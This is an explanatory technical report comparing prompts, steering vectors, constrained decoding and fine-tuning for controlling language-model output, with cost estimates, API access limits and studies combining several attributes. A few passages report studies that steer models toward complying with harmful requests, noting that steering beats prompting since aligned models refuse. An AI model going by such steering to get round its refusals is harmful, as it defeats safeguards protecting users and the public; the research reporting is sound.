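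Masking takes more computation when a model doesn't generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in tokens in any order, so a program has to check whether all the gaps can still be filled validly. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) reports that doing this increased generation time by less than a factor of two on average.

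### When a prompt is nearly free

*On representation steering* argues that prompts add so little overhead that efficiency is a weak reason to prefer steering vectors. The conclusion is mostly right, but the numbers behind it are unreliable. For a 400-token prompt in a 16,384-token context, the extra arithmetic is 0.001% in the paper's text, 0.06% in its table and 0.11% by its formula. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and assumes keys and values of only 64 entries per layer, although a model of the stated width usually has thousands.

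A better estimate counts both parts. At each layer, attention to $m$ prompt tokens takes $md$ multiplications to compare the query with the keys and another $md$ to average the values. A standard layer has about $12d^2$ weights, so the prompt increases the arithmetic by

$$\frac{2mdL}{12d^2L} = \frac{m}{6d}$$

For a 200-token prompt and $d = 4{,}096$, the increase is 0.8%. If the context holds another 4,000 tokens, attention already uses more compute, so the increase is 0.7%.

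The same prompt needs more memory than a steering vector. Each token adds a key and a value of 4,096 entries each at every one of 32 layers. That is 0.5 MB per token at two bytes per entry, so the prompt's 200 tokens take 105 MB, while the vector takes 8 KB. Many newer models reduce the difference by sharing keys and values between attention heads. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, 200 tokens take 27 MB. In either model, the prompt takes about 5% of the cache for a context of 4,200 tokens.

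The model must also read the prompt before it writes anything. Reading 200 tokens takes about two-thirds as much arithmetic as writing a 300-token reply, but is much faster because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. If many requests begin with the same text, a server can store the cache for that text and avoid processing it again.

Commercial prices reflect the saving. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists $10 per million input tokens, $0.25 per million tokens read from a stored cache and $50 per million output tokens. At these prices, a 300-token reply costs 1.5 cents, and a 200-token prompt adds 13% to that if the model has to process it or 0.3% if it is in the cache. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives minimums of 512 to 4,096 tokens for Amazon's Bedrock service, so a 200-token prompt is too short to store by itself.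 The minimum applies to all the text up to the end of the stored section, so the prompt qualifies if it comes with enough other fixed text, such as examples or tool descriptions.

A prompt adds little to the total computation when it is cached or when the reply is long. It accounts for much of the computation when a program sends a new 200-token instruction with a 50-token review to get a one-word answer, because the instruction is then about 80% of the tokens.

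### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

The ratios above (0.99 for Meta-Ctrl, 1.1 for TRACE, 1.6 for GeDi and 52 for Plug and Play) don't give a reliable ranking, because only the last two come from the same experiment. The ratio also depends on the speed of the base model. GeDi added 35 milliseconds to a model that took 60. Adding 35 milliseconds to the model in the Meta-Ctrl test, which took only 20.9, would give a ratio of 2.7. Neither 1.6 nor 2.7 can be used to predict how fast GeDi would run on that model and hardware.

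The ratio also depends on what limits the hardware. When a laptop serves one user, it spends most of each run reading the model's weights from memory. Asadulaev found that a run over eight tokens took only 1.6 times as long as a run over one, since both read the weights once. Eight parallel samples might therefore take much less than eight times as long as one. A busy data centre already fills each run with tokens from many users, so seven extra samples take up space that other requests could use. A customer who pays per output token pays for all eight samples.

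Prompts can also require more memory reads when users share a server. For one user, the prompt's 105 MB of cached keys and values is small compared with the 14 GB of weights. With 16 users, the server still reads the weights once per step, but it may read the prompt's entries 16 times, or 1.7 GB in total. Software that detects a common prompt can avoid some of these repeated reads.

Grammars have a similar problem when every customer uses a different format. In Asadulaev's test, storing the allowed tokens for every parser state took up to 1.5 GB per grammar, and the laptop ran out of memory at the fifteenth grammar. Recomputing the allowed tokens at each step reduced this to about 3 MB per grammar. The recomputation took 7 to 18 microseconds, compared with 7 to 15 milliseconds for the model run.

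Steering vectors take little memory, but the server has to add the right vector to each user's hidden states at the right layer. GeDi needs a second model to run alongside the first at every token, and Plug and Play needs backward passes, which ordinary serving software doesn't provide. A method that uses few operations can still take weeks to implement.

### What access each method needs

| Access | What it allows |
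|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts, examples, and choosing among several finished outputs |
| A format option from the provider | Masking for the formats the provider supports |
| Token probabilities | Importance weights, and some guided decoding among the listed tokens |
| A logit bias | A fixed bonus or penalty for chosen tokens |
| Weights and hidden states | Learned prefixes, steering vectors, probes, Plug and Play, and any decoding method |

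A logit bias set once per request works like a steering vector added after the last layer. Methods such as FUDGE and DExperts instead need to change the probabilities after each token. If an interface returns probabilities, a program can imitate these methods by requesting one token at a time, but a 300-token reply takes 300 requests.

In late 2026, the main commercial interfaces offered good access to the input and to format masking, but little access to the stages between them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from requests unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in some cheaper models in the family. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists a fixed temperature of 1, a minimum top-p of 0.99 and no support for top-k.

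Google also reduced access to token probabilities. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* had presented them as a way to see the model's choices. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them. The reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer do.

Format masking is much easier to get. According to tianpan.co's *Structured Outputs and Constrained Decoding* (2026), every major provider now offers it. The developer sends a schema, a description of the required JSON fields, and the provider compiles it into a grammar. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the costs and limits for Claude:

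- **Compilation.** The first request with a new schema takes longer. The service then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and it rejects schemas that take more than 180 seconds to compile.
- **Tokens.** The service adds a system prompt that explains the format. Changing the format also makes the conversation's stored prompt cache unusable.
- **Rules.** A schema can't refer to itself or set a minimum and maximum for a number. A restaurant rating from 1 to 5 therefore needs a list of the five allowed values.
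- **Guarantee.** A refusal, like a cut-off reply, may not match the schema.

The grammar applies only to the final answer, so Claude can reason freely first. However, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that supply the opening words of its reply, so developers can no longer use this technique to make it start with a brace or in a particular tone.

None of these options lets a customer add a vector to the hidden states. To use steering vectors or custom decoding, a customer generally has to run an open-weight model or persuade the provider to add the feature.

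### Comparison with fine-tuning

Nearly all the work in fine-tuning is preparation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering is also a way of adapting a model, and compares it with training and prompting on eight criteria, including reversibility, specificity and computational cost. The following table applies the comparison to the 7-billion-weight model used above.

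| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To undo it | Reload the old weights | Remove the added matrices | Delete the text | Stop adding the vector |
| Where it applies | Every request to that copy | Every request that uses the matrices | One conversation | One request or a few tokens |
| Storage per attribute | 14 GB | About 17 MB | About 1 KB as text, 105 MB in the cache | 8 KB |
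| Extra work per token | None | None if merged into the weights | Attention to the prompt | One vector addition |

The LoRA figure is for rank-8 updates to the four attention matrices in every layer. Merging the updates into the weights removes the small amount of extra computation per token, but the merged model then applies the attribute for all its users. Keeping them separate lets one server handle different attributes.

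Steering is clearly easier to reverse than full fine-tuning, but prompts and separate LoRA matrices are also easy to remove. Steering is local in the sense that a developer can limit a vector to one request or one token, which is hard to do with weights, but the vector may still change attributes other than the intended one. Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as highly specific, but accuracy on maths problems fell sharply in Bao and colleagues' test of unrelated concepts. Ostermann and colleagues base their comparison on earlier papers, without new experiments, and call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

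Ostermann and colleagues recommend training for permanent changes that apply everywhere, prompts for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context. The first two recommendations make sense on cost. A restaurant site that always wants simple wording can spread the cost of training over millions of reviews, but it may save little. At the Claude prices above, a 200-token prompt costs $2,000 per million requests without a cache and $50 with one, so avoiding a cached prompt rarely justifies a training project, though better control might. The cost argument for steering is weaker, because steering saves little over a cached prompt and, as Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge, developers still rely on custom code and manual tuning.

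## Several attributes and several control points at once

Most of the tests described so far involved one attribute and one control point. But a developer building a restaurant site might want a review that is short, cheerful, in German and valid JSON. The developer can make all four requests at one control point or spread them over several, and the requests can interfere with one another either way.

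### Many rules in one prompt

Adding rules to a prompt gives a model more chances to break one, and each rule may also become harder to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both effects in 15 models with up to 12 rules per prompt. A program checked every rule, such as a ban on a letter or an exact number of paragraphs. With $k$ rules in the prompt, the average success rate per rule was close to

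$$72\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

When given eight rules, the models followed each rule 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Breaking one rule was only weakly related to breaking another, except when two rules depended on the same feature; for example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on that number. If every model had followed each rule 41% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.08% of texts would have followed all eight. The actual 5.7% is higher, presumably because the average mixes strong and weak models.

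GPT-5.5 did best, but it still failed on more than half the prompts when given seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models did so with three rules or fewer. Asking a model to plan first didn't help, and letting it correct itself or keeping the best of five attempts allowed it to handle only one or two more rules. Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure twice as much as compliance with rules about words. The test didn't include any GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may be able to handle more rules.

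Soft attributes can conflict more directly. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Instruct got the sentiment right 85.9% of the time and the topic right 91.2% of the time when asked for only one of them. When asked for both, it succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with the 78% expected if the two were independent. GPT-4 succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with an expected 86%. Sentiment and topic both affect what a text describes, so a joyful text about a disaster is hard to write, whereas a banned letter has little to do with the number of paragraphs. The combined task may also have been harder in other ways. Training all of Qwen's weights on synthetic examples raised its score on the combined task to 75.6%.

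### Multiplying attribute probabilities

Decoding methods can combine two attributes by multiplying their probabilities. For a finished text $x$ and attributes $s_1$ and $s_2$, TRACE assumes

$$p(s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \mid x) = p(s_1 \mid x)\,p(s_2 \mid x)$$

This assumption is mild. It requires only that, once we know the text, learning whether it counts as political tells us nothing more about whether it counts as toxic. Political texts can still be toxic more often than others.

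Multiplying the forecasts for an unfinished text also assumes that the attributes are independent across its possible endings. Suppose a text has two equally likely endings, one political and toxic, the other neither. The chances of a political text and of a non-toxic text are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But neither ending is both political and non-toxic, so the true chance is zero. If both classifiers are products of token weights, a program can avoid this error by multiplying the two weights for each token before it looks ahead. Weng and colleagues describe both procedures. One version of their experiment strengthened only the political forecast, so the experiment probably multiplied the forecasts.

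They tested the combination with GPT-2 Large on 7,500 prompts. The political score is a classifier's average rating from 0 to 1.

| Control | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0.17 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic | 2.6% | 0.17 | 27.3 |
| Political | 24.4% | 0.33 | 29.3 |
| Both | 2.7% | 0.34 | 29.7 |
| Both, with stronger political control | 2.4% | 0.52 | 32.8 |

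Controlling one attribute hardly changed the other, and adding detoxification to political control raised perplexity by only 0.4. But Weng and colleagues found no significant conflict between the two attributes in the dataset, so attributes that rarely occur together would be a harder test of the multiplication.

### Steering vectors that overlap

Two steering vectors interfere directly if they point partly in the same direction. Take vectors of length 1 for politeness and formality, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, whose cosine is 0.5. If a developer adds them with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the hidden state moves along the two directions by

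$$\text{politeness: } \alpha + 0.5\beta, \qquad \text{formality: } \beta + 0.5\alpha$$

With both strengths at 2, the state moves by 3 along each direction, 50% more than intended. A developer who wants polite but informal text might use strengths of 2 and −2, but then the state moves by only 1 in each intended direction. To move it by the full 2 and −2, the developer needs strengths of 4 and −4. The total change has a length of 4, compared with 2.8 if the vectors were at right angles, and larger changes do more damage to the text.

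*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* tested nearly orthogonal vectors that controlled output language, brevity, and compliance with harmful requests in Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It applied each vector at a layer where that vector worked well alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, this was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two.

Steering language and compliance together beat prompting on all four models, as did steering all three attributes. But aligned models often refuse harmful requests even when a prompt tells them not to, so prompting was a weak baseline in these comparisons. Models readily provide language and brevity on request, and steering these two together mostly did worse than prompting. The researchers suggest that this is because the language and brevity vectors overlap, but they found the overlap at late layers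 and added the vectors at earlier ones, so it may not be the main cause.

### Gates that learn to work together

Vectors at right angles can still interfere, because later layers respond to the combined hidden state. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, address this by learning how strongly to apply each vector at each token. They build on contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), a method from Hsu and colleagues. At every layer, the direction $d_a$ for attribute $a$ is a difference in means scaled to length 1, and a small gate computes the strength from the current state:

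$$\alpha_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \sum_a \alpha_a d_a$$

The strength can be negative. Training changes only $w_a$ and $b_a$ to make example texts with the attribute more probable. A penalty keeps the gate from shutting off by pulling the strength towards a constant that works well for the model.

Gates trained separately can fail when a developer combines them. Suppose German is the direction (1, 0), formality is (0, 1), and the trained German gate sets its vector's strength to $2 - 0.5y$, where $y$ is the second number in the state. When the German gate is used alone, $y$ is near 0 and the strength is about 2. If the formality vector has raised $y$ to 4 at an earlier layer, the strength falls to 0, even though the two directions are at right angles. Joint training starts from the separate gates and adjusts them with all the vectors active, so each gate is trained on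 the states that occur when the vectors are combined.

The team tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on nine languages and 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality and refusal. They tested all 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, as well as 108 combinations of three attributes. Most control scores are harmonic means of the scores for the attribute and for relevance to the question, out of 100. The knowledge scores are accuracy on general tests, averaged over two Llama models that scored 70.7 without steering.

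| Method | Control, one attribute | Control, two | Knowledge, one | Knowledge, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 | – | – |
| Constant strength | 74.8 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 41.6 |
| Separate gates | 84.1 | 64.8 | 68.1 | – |
| Joint gates | – | 82.5 | – | 63.9 |

With three attributes, joint gates scored at least 80 for control on every model. Their knowledge score was 61.2, compared with 39.2 for constant strengths.

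Constant steering lost a third of its control score when the team added a second vector, although the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Part of the loss may have occurred because the team chose each strength for a single attribute and did not lower it for pairs. *ORBIT* (2026), which rotates hidden states within a space shared by all the attributes, did no better, scoring 48.2. After joint training, the gates tended to act more strongly at the same tokens, but more often with opposite signs, one adding its direction while the other subtracted its own. This suggests that combining vectors depends on coordinating their strengths as well as separating their directions.

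The lead over prompting is less certain. For single attributes, prompting's average includes scores of 8.4 for complying with harmful requests and 15.4 for toxicity, both of which aligned models are trained to refuse. Without these two, prompting averages 86.8 and the gates 84.8. Refusals don't explain the whole lead for pairs, since joint gates in Llama 3.1 8B also scored about 80 at combining a language with humour, against about 70 for prompts. Most of that difference came from requests for English answers to questions in several languages, where the prompt scored below 30. The prompts were single sentences without examples, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap. Each new combination of attributes also needs its own joint training, although 60 examples and 32 training steps are enough.

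### A prompt and a steering method together

A developer can also request the same attribute at two control points. Heyman and Vandeputte tried this with 12 kinds of script-checkable formatting request from the IFEval benchmark. They used the single-layer version of their replacement method, with a learned strength for each token. Here they trained it to make correct responses more probable rather than to copy a prompt's hidden states. With neither an instruction nor steering, the models met the requests 7% to 12% of the time.

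| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both | If failures were independent | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The fifth column assumes that a response fails only when both methods would have failed alone, and that their failures are unrelated. For Phi-3-mini, this gives 1 − 0.275 × 0.372 = 89.8%. All four measured results are within about two points of the predictions, so the two methods seem to fail on largely different requests, although averages over 12 kinds of request can't prove it. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which adds the two effects in log odds, would predict 97%, but they tested it on personas and examples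 in the prompt.

A vector that has no effect alone can make a prompt more effective. A trained vector with a fixed strength left Phi-3-mini's accuracy at 11.6% when used alone, but raised its accuracy with the prompt from 72.5% to 78.9%. One reason may be that the prompt supplies details the vector lacks, such as the number of sections, and the vector makes the model more likely to act on them.

The loss of coherence ranged from 0.2 points for Gemma 2 9B to 6 for Mistral. Braun and colleagues also got their strongest control over summaries by combining a prompt with a vector.

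Using two methods to control the same attribute is safer if the second takes account of the first. If a prompt already gives a 90% chance of a positive review, the exact reweighting rule can't raise any token's probability by more than a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A fixed vector or a fixed bonus on the logits doesn't adjust for the prompt, so a developer should choose its strength with the prompt in place.

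### Giving each control point its own task

Another option is to use each control point for the parts of the request it handles best. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9), but prompting scored much higher on imitating public figures (89.1 to 51.4). A vector can strengthen a general tendency, but it does not easily supply the many facts that make up a particular person.

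For the restaurant site, this suggests putting the facts about the meal in the prompt and using a mask for the JSON. A steering vector could adjust the warmth if wording alone gives too little control. Taking the format out of the prompt leaves fewer rules to compete there, and rules about structure suffered most in Vasileva's test. But the model still needs to know about the format, because a mask works well only when the model already tends to write what the mask allows.

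Suppose the prompt asks for the rating in words, while the mask allows only digits. After `{"stars": `, the model might give "four" a probability of 0.90, "5" 0.06 and "4" 0.04. With the mask, the output is "5" 60% of the time, although "four" and "4" together had a probability of 0.94. The JSON is valid, but the rating is usually wrong. If the prompt asks for a digit, most of that 0.90 should move to "4", and the mask removes little. A developer can detect such conflicts by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step.

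A mask can also conflict with a prompt through the words it forces the model to write. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) gave seven models maths problems and enforced JSON with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or an instruction to solve the problem step by step, and varied the name separately in the prompt's description of the format and in the mask. The table gives accuracy on school maths for four of the models.

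| Model | "Steps" in both | Instruction in mask only | Instruction in prompt only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction lowered accuracy by 12 points when it appeared only in the mask and raised it by 8 points when the prompt also included the same name. The drop probably occurred because the mask forced the model to write a name that contradicted the prompt. A distilled DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern on harder problems. Its accuracy was 41.8% without the instruction, 24.0% with it only in the mask, and 47.4% with it in both the mask and the prompt.

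Matching names did not help every model. Qwen2.5 3B improved when the instruction was in either place alone, but did worse with both than with neither. Most of the differences on the harder problems were too small to be conclusive. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends measuring accuracy with and without the mask on the model the developer intends to use. The test also needs a length limit that leaves enough room for the model's reasoning. In an early run, Qwen3-8B appeared to get only 27.2% right because the limit had cut off its reasoning.
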